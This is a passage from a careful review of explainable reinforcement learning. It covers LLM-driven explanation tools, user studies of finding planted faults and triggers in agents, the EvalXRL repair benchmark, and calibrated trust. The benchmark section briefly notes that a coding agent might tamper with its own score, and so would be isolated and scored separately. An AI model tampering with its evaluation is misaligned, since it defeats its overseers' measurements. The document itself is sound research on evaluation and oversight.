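Slow changes are a reasonable meaning of "conservative" for pumps, but not for every agent. A passenger who asks why a self-driving car doesn't drive more conservatively probably wants it to brake earlier. If the car can brake by any amount, the same rule with $\alpha = 0.3$ would start braking at the same moment but increase the deceleration gradually, to 2.9 m/s² in the first tenth of a second and 5.0 m/s² in the next, instead of 9.8 m/s² at once. At 50 km/h, this adds nearly three metres to the stopping distance, so the tool would report that conservative driving is more dangerous.

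The formula also smooths the actions the agent originally took. A controller built to be cautious would respond when the water level lagged behind, but the smoothed actions don't adjust to the lag. The comparison may therefore make caution look worse than it is.

### How well TalkToAgent worked

To test the coordinator, Kim and colleagues wrote 90 questions: 20 each on feature importance, expected outcomes, alternative actions and alternative behaviour, and ten on alternative policies. They ran the test ten times with each of four models. GPT-4.1 picked the right type of tool for 97.5% of the questions when its instructions included a few worked examples, and for 96.6% without them. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, picked correctly for 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most errors involved requests like "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled.

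GPT-4.1 also extracted the right arguments every time, including a suitable $\alpha$. However, no single value of $\alpha$ is correct for "conservative", which makes this result less impressive. More importantly, the researchers wrote the questions knowing which tools existed. An engineer who has never seen the tools may ask a question that fits none of them or several.

The riskiest part is writing a new controller, because the code may crash or do something other than what the user asked. When code fails, the debugger suggests a correction, the coder rewrites the code, and the evaluator checks the resulting actions. In one case, the user had asked for pump 1 to run at its maximum whenever the level in tank 1 fell below 0.2, and the evaluator reported that it did not. Kim and colleagues tried ten requests seven times each, with up to ten attempts per request. The debugger reduced the number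 of attempts and complete failures. Without it, the coder often kept making the same kind of error, such as combining lists of different lengths.

A successful run means only that the code ran without an error and the evaluator, which is also an LLM, found no fault with it. In the published pseudocode, code that runs without an error on the first attempt skips the evaluator. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the text describes a check on all generated code.

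Kim and colleagues judged the final explanations themselves, using a few examples, and did not run a user study, so we don't know whether TalkToAgent helps engineers understand an agent. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and current models would probably choose tools and write code more reliably.

TalkToAgent requires the policy network, a simulator and the reward code. Questions about feature importance need only the network and some typical inputs, but all the others need a simulator. Somebody also has to describe the controlled system in the LLM's instructions. The tools explain particular moments, so they cannot answer a general question such as "When does the agent lower the voltage?"

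### Letting the language model experiment

TalkToAgent answers a question by choosing a tool. AXIS, the system Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) present in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, lets the LLM run a series of experiments in a simulator. The LLM has four commands: remove an agent, add one, make an agent act differently from a certain time, or look up what an agent was doing.

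In one driving scenario, a user asks why vehicle 0 changed to the left lane. The LLM first removes vehicle 1, and vehicle 0 stays in its lane. It then puts vehicle 1 back and forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane, which makes the drive slower and less safe. Next, it looks up what vehicles 1 and 2 were doing, and finds that vehicle 1 was moving into vehicle 0's lane while vehicle 2 was giving way. The LLM drafts an explanation after each experiment, then combines the results into a final answer that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path. It can stop when it decides it has enough information, and must stop after ten rounds. The LLMs used about five rounds on average.

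AXIS follows a psychological theory about which causes people mention when they explain an event. If a drunk driver hits a tree, the crash depended on both the drinking and the tree. People name the drinking because, across similar situations, crashes are much more strongly associated with drunk drivers than with that particular tree. AXIS looks for such causes by varying the situation and checking whether the agent still takes the same action.

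AXIS removes a vehicle from the simulation itself, so the other vehicles react to a consistent scene, which is not possible with masking. CEMA, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, needs a probabilistic model, while AXIS needs a simulator in which it can override the agents' actions. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) wrote in an earlier version of the paper that most environments for training several RL agents together would meet this requirement.

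They have not tested this, however. The vehicles in their experiments chose their actions with search algorithms, not policies learned through RL. There were ten scenarios with up to five vehicles and up to three questions each. Another LLM, Claude 3.5, took the place of human users. It compared each explanation with one written by the researchers, rated its correctness from 1 to 5, and used it to predict a vehicle's goal and next action from four options. For comparison, the same LLMs wrote explanations from a description of the scenario without a simulator:

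| LLM | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation at all, the judge predicted the goal correctly 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time.

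The correctness ratings rose for all five LLMs, but the comparison favours AXIS. Its ratings are for the best explanation from any round, chosen by the judge's own scores, while the LLMs without a simulator had only one attempt. Taking the best of several attempts would raise the average even if the experiments added nothing. A real user would get the last explanation, which may not be the best. The predictions played no part in choosing the best explanation, but their standard errors were about ten percentage points, so most of the differences in the last two columns could be due to chance. Next-action predictions got worse for three of the five LLMs.

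The failures show that an LLM can run a simulator correctly and still fail to test the right thing. In two scenarios, another vehicle behaved irrationally. The LLMs seemed to assume that everybody follows the rules of the road, so they never tried making a vehicle break them. In three others, a building or another object hid a vehicle. Although their instructions mentioned this possibility, the LLMs either missed the hidden vehicle's role or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden. Llama 3.3 sometimes removed a vehicle it had not tested before and then based its whole explanation on this last experiment.

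Rachum and colleagues point to a similar problem in tests of LLMs that search other AI models for hidden flaws. Tools that scored well on their own often failed to help the LLM using them.

### Conversation and templates in AI planning

The best evidence on how people use such a system comes from AI planning, not RL. A planning program receives a description of the possible actions and searches for a sequence that achieves the user's goals, rather than learning by trial and error. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM chat with a template interface for questions about such plans.

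The 131 participants planned an afternoon for a family that did not have time for every activity. Each of the 19 activities was worth one to three points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the best combination. An explanation program had already computed all 224 minimal conflicts, which are sets of activities that do not all fit but would if any one were removed.

Suppose the plan includes a child's sports match, and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" One LLM role translates this into the formal question type "how can this goal be achieved?" The explanation program returns the activity to give up, and another LLM role writes, "You'd need to cancel the sports match." Participants with the template interface chose from a fixed list of question types and received the same program's answers in standard wording.

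| | Chat (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Average time | 13.9 min | 14.0 min |
| Questions per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The chat made almost no difference to the results, but participants found it significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. They also asked half as many questions, partly because one question in the chat could cover many goals. For example, "Can I add any other activity?" made the program check every remaining activity. On average, the chat group asked 11.4 questions, which led to 41.7 such checks.

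People who asked more questions tended to score higher in the chat group, but not in the template group. This does not prove that the questions helped, since more motivated participants may have both asked more and planned better.

After many people in a pilot study struggled to come up with questions, as some LangXRL users did, Fouilhé and colleagues added an LLM role that suggests up to three at a time. Participants then chose a suggestion, rather than writing their own question, 62% of the time. The suggestions help, but they also steer people towards what the LLM selects as relevant.

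Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the LLM had translated 91 correctly. This figure is more realistic than TalkToAgent's 97.5% because the questions came from people using the system, although the LLM had suggested many of them. In most of the errors, the LLM either asked for clarification it did not need or treated a new question as a follow-up and answered it without running the explanation program.

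### Which mistakes users can notice

If the LLM picks the wrong tool, the answer often doesn't fit the question. Someone who asks what would have happened without braking and gets a list of important inputs will probably rephrase. The mistake is harder to notice with "Why did the car brake?", since the question could be about the inputs or the consequences, and either answer would seem reasonable. Users are least likely to notice when no tool has run, because an answer from the LLM's memory reads just like a calculated one. Fouilhé and colleagues' chat gives users a clue, because it restates the question before answering only if it is about to run the explanation program.

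**Wrong arguments** are easy to miss. The braking car makes ten decisions per second, so "ten seconds into the drive" means step 100. An LLM that passes on 10 instead will get a correct explanation of the wrong moment. To guard against this, TalkToAgent instructs its coordinator not to convert times or rescale values. Users can notice the mistake if the interface shows the moment it is explaining, as LangXRL does.

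If the system **misreads a vague word**, the user can't tell from the answer. For example, "A more conservative controller would have done worse" doesn't show that the system took "conservative" to mean an $\alpha$ of 0.3. TalkToAgent plots the altered voltages, so an engineer might spot the problem, but a passenger can't be expected to read such a chart. Restating the question would help if the restatement included the definition, such as "I compared this with a car that applies its brakes more gradually." In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, however, the LLM writes the restatement and the formal question separately, so the two might not match. A fixed template that puts the actual command into words would prevent this mismatch.

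**Errors in the tool** are invisible to almost everyone. Kim and colleagues found and corrected a mistake in their own feature-importance code. Their conclusions stayed the same, but the explainer had described the faulty numbers as fluently as the correct ones. Some errors in generated code are easier to catch. For example, when the coder splits the reward into parts, a program can check that the parts add up to the original reward. This check would reveal a missing penalty but not a wrong label.

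Finally, the **narration can go beyond the tool's output**. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the user asks what the agent is trying to achieve. The explainer answers that the agent's action is mainly aimed at correcting tank 2, citing the fact that tank 2 had the largest penalty immediately after the action. But this shows only that tank 2 was furthest from its target, which could also be true if the agent were ignoring it. To support a claim about the agent's aim, the tool would have to compare the action with an alternative.

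In another example, the user asks whether doing the opposite would stop the level in tank 1 from first moving the wrong way. Kim and colleagues report that it did in simulation, but it also disturbed tank 2 more and made control worse overall. The explainer's published answer omits the benefit and states that the change "worsens both instant and long-term control". An engineer could find the benefit by looking at the chart, but someone who reads only the text would conclude that the idea had no merit.

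A program that compared every number in the text with the tool's output would miss both mistakes, because neither involves a wrong number. The explainer's instructions may even encourage such mistakes by requiring it to relate each result to how the tanks work. The text therefore mixes the tool's findings with the LLM's background knowledge, and users cannot tell which is which unless the interface also shows the original result.

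## Finding an agent's faults and limits

Fouilhé and colleagues' planning experiment showed that people can find a tool helpful without getting better results from it. Researchers judging a tool for finding an agent's faults therefore need to know what people can do with its explanations, as well as how much they like them.

### Ways to measure whether an explanation helped

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) criticize XRL researchers for often calling an explanation successful because participants rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose. They still consider ratings useful, because people may not use a tool they dislike. Rachum and colleagues see each kind of evaluation as reflecting a different view of what it means to understand something, such as feeling that one understands it, being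 able to predict it, or being able to fix it when it breaks.

| Measure | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Say how satisfied, confident or well informed they feel | People may feel that they understand when they do not |
| Prediction | Predict the agent's next action or identify its goal | People can predict behaviour without knowing its cause |
| Fault-finding | Look for faults that researchers have planted | Planted faults may be unlike real ones |
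| Repair | Change the agent so that it performs better | Success also depends on programming skill |

The braking car with a discount factor of 0.3 shows the weakness of prediction. After watching it hit two pedestrians, a user could predict that it will keep its speed the next time without knowing that the discount factor is wrong.

Gyevnar and Towers add that predicting a single action reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds of actions to reach its goal. They suggest also training several agents in the same environment with different reward functions and asking participants which goal an agent is pursuing. But each test limits what an explanation may contain. For example, if participants have to predict the next action, the explanation cannot name that action.

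They also recommend a group that receives no explanation, because people may do just as well by watching the agent or guessing. The tests of LangXRL and ASQ-IT compared each tool with another tool and had no such group.

### The LangXRL test

Wu and colleagues compared LangXRL with the method from *Rationalization*, which imitates human commentary. Seven RL developers and seven end users of those developers' models tried both tools on two tasks, driving in a simulator and fighting a small battle in StarCraft II. Each session lasted about an hour.

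To test fault-finding, Wu and colleagues changed the agent's decision at ten time steps in each task. The developers then reported every decision that seemed abnormal. When they reported an unaltered decision, other RL practitioners judged whether it really was abnormal.

In the driving task, seven developers each looked for ten errors. With LangXRL, they found 61 out of a possible 70. They also reported 33 unaltered decisions, and the reviewers agreed that 27 of these were abnormal. When Wu and colleagues changed all the reported decisions, the agents' success rate rose from 20.6% to 62.3%. They describe the StarCraft results as similar.

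In a second test, each of the 14 participants replaced one RL agent for ten episodes of each task, driving one of the cars or controlling one unit in a team while RL agents controlled the rest. The idea was that people who know the agents' weaknesses should work better alongside them.

| Result | LangXRL | Comparison tool |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found (driving) | 87.1% | 66.2% |
| False reports, as published (driving) | 18.2% | 30.7% |
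| Episodes in which the participant reached the destination | 90.3% | 68.4% |
| StarCraft battles won | 65.2% | 51.5% |

Participants also rated both tools on a seven-point scale. The table gives the median ratings, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Statement | Rated by | LangXRL | Comparison tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps me pinpoint the agents' limitations | Developers | 6.0 (5.0–6.5) | 5.0 (3.5–6.0) |
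| I know where the agent works and how to collaborate with it | End users | 6.0 (5.0–6.0) | 5.0 (3.5–6.0) |
| It gives enough detail about the agent's reasoning | Everyone | 5.0 (4.25–6.0) | 3.0 (2.0–4.0) |
| The explanations fit the agent's behaviour | Everyone | 5.5 (5.0–6.75) | 4.0 (3.0–5.0) |
| The explanations are reasonable in most situations | Everyone | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The explanations are easy to understand | Everyone | 4.5 (3.25–5.75) | 5.0 (3.25–5.75) |
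| I like the interface | Everyone | 5.0 (4.25–6.0) | 3.5 (3.0–5.0) |

LangXRL's clearest advantage was the detail it gave about the agent's reasoning, which fits its aim of avoiding oversimplification. The two tools tied on how well they covered most situations, although the top quarter of ratings began at 6.0 for LangXRL and 5.0 for the other tool.

### Checking the arithmetic

Several of the published figures are inconsistent:

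- **False reports.** Wu and colleagues define this rate as the share of all reported decisions that were not abnormal. With LangXRL, this is 6 of 94, or 6.4%. The published 18.2% is 6 of the 33 reports about unaltered decisions. The paper does not give the counts behind the comparison tool's 30.7%.
- **Planted errors.** The comparison tool's 66.2% does not correspond to a whole number of errors out of 70. Finding 46 would be 65.7%, and finding 47 would be 67.1%.
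- **Success rates.** Fourteen people playing ten episodes each makes 140 episodes per task and tool. None of the four published success rates corresponds to a whole number out of 140.
- **Gains.** The abstract gives gains of 25.1% for driving and 16.9% for StarCraft. The published success rates imply 21.9 and 13.7 percentage points, or relative gains of 32.0% and 26.6%.
- **Corrected decisions.** With the comparison tool, changing the reported decisions improved the agents' performance "by 25.7%". This could mean a success rate of 46.3% or one of 25.9%.

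Some participants may have skipped episodes or dropped out of part of the test, which would explain a few of these figures. None of the discrepancies reverses a result, but the size of LangXRL's advantage is uncertain. Wu and colleagues report no significance tests and do not say which tool people used first. If most people used the comparison tool first, they had more practice at driving and fighting by the time they were tested with LangXRL.

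### What the planted errors tested

The type of planted error also favoured LangXRL. Its explanations come from the agent's network, which had not chosen the altered actions, so explanation and action often did not match. One developer described using this mismatch as a clue. StarCraft agents with low health tend to hide, so if LangXRL highlighted low health while the agent attacked, something had gone wrong. The comparison tool had learned to write a plausible comment on whatever the agent did, which hides the mismatch.

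This is an advantage of faithful explanations, but only for faults outside the policy, such as a loose connection between the car's computer and its brakes. When the fault is in the policy, as in the car with the wrong discount factor, the network itself chooses the bad action, and the explanation will be consistent with that action.

Some participants' comments suggest that LangXRL can also help users find faults in the policy. One participant said that the driving agent always ignored bicycles coming from the right. Another said that the StarCraft agents rarely used information from more than three steps earlier, and suggested a different kind of recurrent network. The paper reports no test of either diagnosis.

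### Looking for a trigger with ASQ-IT

Amitai and colleagues planted a fault in the agent's behaviour. The agent's car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, at which point a second policy took over and tried to hit other cars. Participants had to work out what triggered the change.

The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS, which showed them up to 40 clips in order of importance. Each student thought aloud while working, with a researcher present, and sessions lasted about 45 minutes on average.

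The students first practised on another faulty agent, choosing its trigger from four options. They then watched two videos of the colliding car and suggested possible triggers. Finally, they used their tool to test these ideas and settled on one answer. An exact answer scored 3 points, a partly correct answer scored 1 and a wrong answer scored 0. In the second stage, students who listed the exact trigger among several ideas scored 2.

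| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after the two videos | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger among the first ideas | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched in the last stage | 30 | 47 |

Groups this small provide little evidence of how much better one tool is. If the same five students would have found the trigger with either tool, a random split of the 13 students would still put at least four of those five in the group of eight about 32% of the time.

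The change in scores is harder to attribute to chance, since a random split of the participants would produce a gap this large in ASQ-IT's favour only about 3.5% of the time. But the HIGHLIGHTS group started with higher scores, which left more room for them to drop. The scoring also changed between the stages. Three of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS group had 2 points, which was no longer a possible score for the final answer, so their scores had to rise or fall.

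The sessions are more informative about how people use the tools. One student using ASQ-IT suspected the correct trigger and asked for clips that began with the car in lane 2 and above another car. The car lost control in those clips. The student then tested the two conditions separately, as an engineer would to isolate a fault. They removed the lane from the query to see whether being above another car was enough, and later tested lane 2 by itself and ruled it out as the trigger.

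HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a suitable clip to appear. Three of the five abandoned the correct trigger for a broader one that was only partly correct. One student said that even 100 videos wouldn't help, because they needed to refute their idea but kept seeing the same behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS also tended to show moments just before a crash, which did not always include the trigger.

However, the trigger suited ASQ-IT because it consisted of two predicates from the tool's menus. Some ASQ-IT users initially suspected the car's speed, which the menus gave them no way to test. If speed had been the trigger, ASQ-IT would have lost much of its advantage.

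### When an explanation makes things worse

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson and colleagues tested explanations on an agent that could not see its own ship in the game *Space Invaders*. Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning each watched one game played by this agent and one by a normal agent. They had to say which agent was faulty and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

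They then saw 20 explanations, ten for each agent. Each explanation showed a moment from the game next to a slightly different picture in which the agent would have acted differently, with the differences highlighted. A neural network generated the second picture for half of the participants, while the other half saw the most similar real picture from a collection of 25 million. Participants noted what each agent seemed to pay attention to, looked at a chart of their own answers and answered the original questions again.

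| | Generated pictures (30 people) | Real pictures (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the faulty agent before the explanations | 17 (57%) | 19 (63%) |
| Identified it afterwards | 27 (90%) | 14 (47%) |
| Knew what it was blind to, before | 0% | 0% |
| Knew what it was blind to, afterwards | 60% | 17% |

The generated pictures worked better than the real ones, although they looked less realistic. They changed little except what mattered to the agent, and the faulty agent's ship never moved in them. Even a set of 25 million real pictures often had none that differed in only one or two ways. Some of the real pictures had extra aliens or came from the start of a new game, and in one the ship had moved, which hid the fault.

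Both groups answered the same questions twice, so practice alone does not explain the first group's improvement. The second group's decline, however, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The paper states in one place that both kinds of picture significantly helped people identify the faulty agent, but its own figures contradict this. Participants also knew that one agent had a faulty sensor and chose from four possible faults, whereas a developer with a real agent does not know whether there is a fault.

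The choice of video clips can mislead people too. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Frogger. One played well. Another saw cars from so far away that it hesitated and often ran out of moves. The third had received such a large penalty for drowning that it never tried to cross the river. The researchers made 11 kinds of video summary, and 77 people judged the agents after watching six of the summaries.

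No kind of summary gave a correct impression of all three agents. Clips of favourable moments left out some weaknesses, while clips of bad or rare moments could suggest that all the agents failed equally. Summaries that mixed opposite extremes, such as common and rare situations, generally did better. But a more varied summary, with one clip of each of six kinds, left viewers least confident and often gave them the wrong impression.

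One of the study's measures is questionable. Viewers said where each agent needed practice, and Sequeira and Gervasio compared their answers with where that agent had died. The agent that avoided the river had never died there, because it stayed on the bank until a car hit it or it ran out of moves. A viewer who correctly said that it needed practice on the river would have counted as wrong.

### Faults that do not affect behaviour

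*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports the study of 124 non-experts that Dazeley and colleagues cite. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets at each step. Each participant saw saliency maps, a reward decomposition shown as bar charts, both or neither. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing the explanation for it, and at the end described how the agent worked.

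The agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forces even when it was about to attack an enemy, a fault that nobody had planted. After training, it attacked friendly forces only when it had no other option, but it had learned with SARSA, so its predictions still reflected random attacks it had made during training. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bar charts. A test of whether people could predict the agent's actions would probably have missed the fault, because it had little visible effect on those actions.

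Seeing both explanations helped people describe the agent, but did not always help them predict what it would do. For three of the 14 decisions, the group with both did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these, people without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while those with both tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) therefore warn that combining the explanations does not always help, in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, the longer account of the study.

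When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. Developers most need to understand surprising decisions like these.

### Four methods compared

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* applies the goal test that Gyevnar and Towers recommend. The researchers trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. One hundred people recruited online saw four kinds of explanation and had to identify the agent's goal from each. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

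| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Felt they understood (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar decision during training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only the videos were clearly better than guessing for every goal. The expected rewards were better than guessing mainly because half of the participants identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life. They only had to notice the minus sign, because no other agent had negative rewards.

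The saliency maps were consistently misleading, as the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, the most common answer was that it wanted to eat dots. This supports Atrey and colleagues' warning against inferring an agent's purpose from a saliency map.

The ratings would have been a poor basis for choosing a method. People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but it helped them far less. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although these came second in accuracy. Confidence was informative only for the videos.

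The test puts SARFA and the description of the next action at a disadvantage, because both explain a single decision and the question was about a long-term goal. Some participants also found the instructions confusing, and each answered only four questions per method. But the agent that tried to lose a life represents a serious fault well, and fewer than half of the answers identified it correctly even with the videos.

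### Having a coding agent make the repairs

None of these studies tested whether people could repair the agent's policy. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi tested this with their Super Mario system, but with only one kind of explanation. Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark called EvalXRL, which would compare many XRL methods by how much they help to repair broken agents. An LLM coding agent would make the repairs instead of a human developer, because using one is much cheaper and faster than recruiting people.

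The coding agent would receive a broken RL agent, its training code and one XRL method, including the method's papers, code and analysis tools. It could use the method repeatedly, change the program and retrain the agent. All this would happen on an isolated system without internet access, and a separate system would measure the repaired agent's performance, so that the coding agent could not tamper with its score:

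$$\text{repair score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

$P$ is the agent's performance on its task, and "clean" refers to the agent without the fault. The main version of the score ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a faulty car avoids a collision in 40% of test episodes, the original car in 95% and the repaired car in 84%. The repair score is (84 − 40)/(95 − 40), or 0.8. If the coding agent can repair the car to 73% without any XRL method, it scores 0.6, and only the remaining 0.2 counts as the method's contribution.

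At the other extreme, Rachum and colleagues would tell the coding agent what the fault is. They expect that even then the agent will not always repair it perfectly. The gap between its score with this help and a perfect score would show how much of the difficulty lies in fixing a fault rather than finding it.

They plan to start with three environments: the treasure-hunting game, the cooling system of a data centre, and traffic lights at several junctions. Some of the planned faults are in the code, such as the discount factor of 0.3, and others come from the agent's surroundings. One cooling agent would have a thermometer that reads 5°C too high, and another would have trained in summer weather but work in winter. They would run each combination of fault and method at least six times.

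Rachum and colleagues predict that different methods will help with different faults, in which case no single ranking would make sense. They also predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a symptom that is real but not the cause. The main score never goes below 0, which could hide such harm, so they will also calculate it without limits. They note that in an earlier benchmark, ALMANACS, no explanation method helped an LLM predict a model's behaviour better than it could without one.

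EvalXRL is still a design, and Rachum and colleagues leave the first test run to a follow-up paper. They warn that the coding agent may already know common RL bugs from its training, and that a method's score will depend partly on how well its documentation is written. They also warn that an explanation that helps an LLM may not help a person, as Hong and Roth's experiment with LLM and human predictions suggests. To check this, Rachum and colleagues propose interviewing about 12 people with software engineering experience.

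A capable coding agent with full access to the training code could notice a discount factor of 0.3 just by reading the program, and then no XRL method could improve its score. It may also find the miscalibrated thermometer this way, because Rachum and colleagues plan to create that fault by changing the code that produces the RL agent's observations. The agent trained in summer is a better test, since its code contains no error.

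The 2024 paper *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* would be a useful model for choosing more realistic faults. In its study, 15 people who worked on deep RL systems searched a program for five faults taken from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The program ran without crashing, but the agent collected less reward than it should have. One fault made the agent choose its actions with the wrong copy of its network. Participants first searched for 15 minutes without the debugging tool, and the researchers then counted how many more faults they found with it. No comparison group continued without the tool, so the study can't show how many of those additional faults participants would have found anyway.

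## Building appropriate trust

Unlike developers, end users usually can't repair the faults they find in an agent. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, can only let it drive or take over. The practitioners in Wu and colleagues' interviews wanted explanations to help with this choice. End users who tried LangXRL mostly agreed that they knew in which situations the agent works, but they could have been wrong.

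### More trust or better decisions

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system, or they can observe **reliance**, which is how often people follow the system's decisions or let it continue. To find out whether trust is appropriate, they also have to compare how much people rely on the system where it performs well and where it performs badly.

Suppose safety drivers each watch a car approach 100 crossings. At each crossing the car decides to brake or drive on, and the driver can reverse the decision. The car is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. With invented numbers, drivers given different explanations might do as follows:

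| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation of where the car fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1–7) | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Right decisions accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 | 76 |
| Wrong decisions accepted (of 20) | 6 | 16 | 3 |
| Good outcomes (of 100) | 86 | 82 | 93 |

An outcome is good when the driver accepts a right decision by the car or reverses a wrong one. Drivers without an explanation reach 86 good outcomes, accepting 72 right decisions and reversing 14 wrong ones. The persuasive explanation raises trust and prevents six needless interventions, but it also leads drivers to accept ten more wrong decisions. The explanation of where the car fails leaves stated trust unchanged. Drivers who receive it accept about as many decisions as those without an explanation (79 instead of 78), but more of the decisions they accept are right.

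A study that measured only trust or agreement would miss this. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. The persuasive explanation would score highest on that measure, with 94 out of 100.

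*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) counts higher trust as a success, even though the agent failed in all four scenarios because the researchers had deliberately made it brittle. Seventy people watched the agent try to complete a recipe in a grid world after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Some participants also saw pictures of what the agent had expected to find. They identified the cause of the failure 65% of the time, against 27% for the others, and reported more trust. The extra trust would be misplaced if they were rating the agent, but it makes sense if they were rating the explanation tool, as the questionnaire statement "I am wary of the tool" suggests.

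Stated trust still matters because it correlates with reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped people's interactions with an AI by their latest trust rating. At higher trust levels, people more often relied on the AI too much (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and less often relied on it too little (−0.90 to −0.74). These correlations compare group averages and would probably be weaker for individual decisions. They suggest that raising everyone's trust would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

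*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of LLM agents, cites earlier evidence that calibrating users' trust is not enough to improve the decisions they make with AI. For example, someone who knows that a self-driving car handles roundabouts badly benefits only if they can drive through one better themselves.

### Showing where the agent fails

Explanations should teach users to recognise when the agent is likely to fail, so that they intervene only then. This requires failures to follow a recognisable pattern. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that an agent that fails on specific tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. Users can learn to take over from a self-driving car that fails only at roundabouts, but they have to constantly watch one that fails at random.

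Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing users what the agent does in **critical states**, where the choice of action matters a great deal. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average action:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. HIGHLIGHTS compares the best action with the worst rather than with the average. Suppose one of the braking car's four actions has a Q-value of −2 and the other three have −92. The best action is then 67.5 above the average. If three actions have −2 and only one has −92, the difference is 22.5, but HIGHLIGHTS gives both states a score of 90. Critical states are therefore more often those where only one action is good. For agents without Q-values, Huang and colleagues suggest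 looking for states where the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This works best if training has encouraged the agent to act randomly when its choice makes little difference, as SAC does.

Users compare the agent's critical states with their own idea of what is critical. If the agent acted correctly in a similar situation, users should leave it in control. If a situation seems critical to them but the agent's critical states include nothing like it, they should take over. The critical states of the car with a discount factor of 0.3 would probably include no pedestrians, which should warn users to take over near pedestrians. Users can learn in this way which critical situations a poor agent fails to recognize, provided they notice what is missing.

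Huang and colleagues tested how seeing an agent's critical states affects trust, using 72 people and the game Pong. One group learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. The others saw a set of critical states that was either flawless or had one defect: a missing critical state, a harmless state presented as critical (in a mild and a more obvious version), or a wrong action. Only the wrong action clearly lowered trust. When a critical state was missing, people trusted the agent about as much as those who saw the flawless set, and they were not significantly more willing to take over from it (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw the flawless set would still have taken over in a critical situation, although they had seen the agent handle similar ones.

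In the main study, 60 people judged two SAC agents that steered a car on a simulated motorway. The better agent had trained for 10,000 iterations and the worse one for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar, at one per 700 and one per 640 time steps, but the worse agent failed in a few simple situations that the better one could handle. Participants saw ten critical states for each agent, randomly selected states, or a minute of driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take over in nine situations, seven of them critical.

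Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also reported trusting the better agent more, but this difference was not significant, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect. However, they were less willing than the other groups to take over from either agent, which is not clearly a good thing for the worse one. The significance test combined all seven critical situations, so it does not show that people intervened specifically where the worse agent fails.

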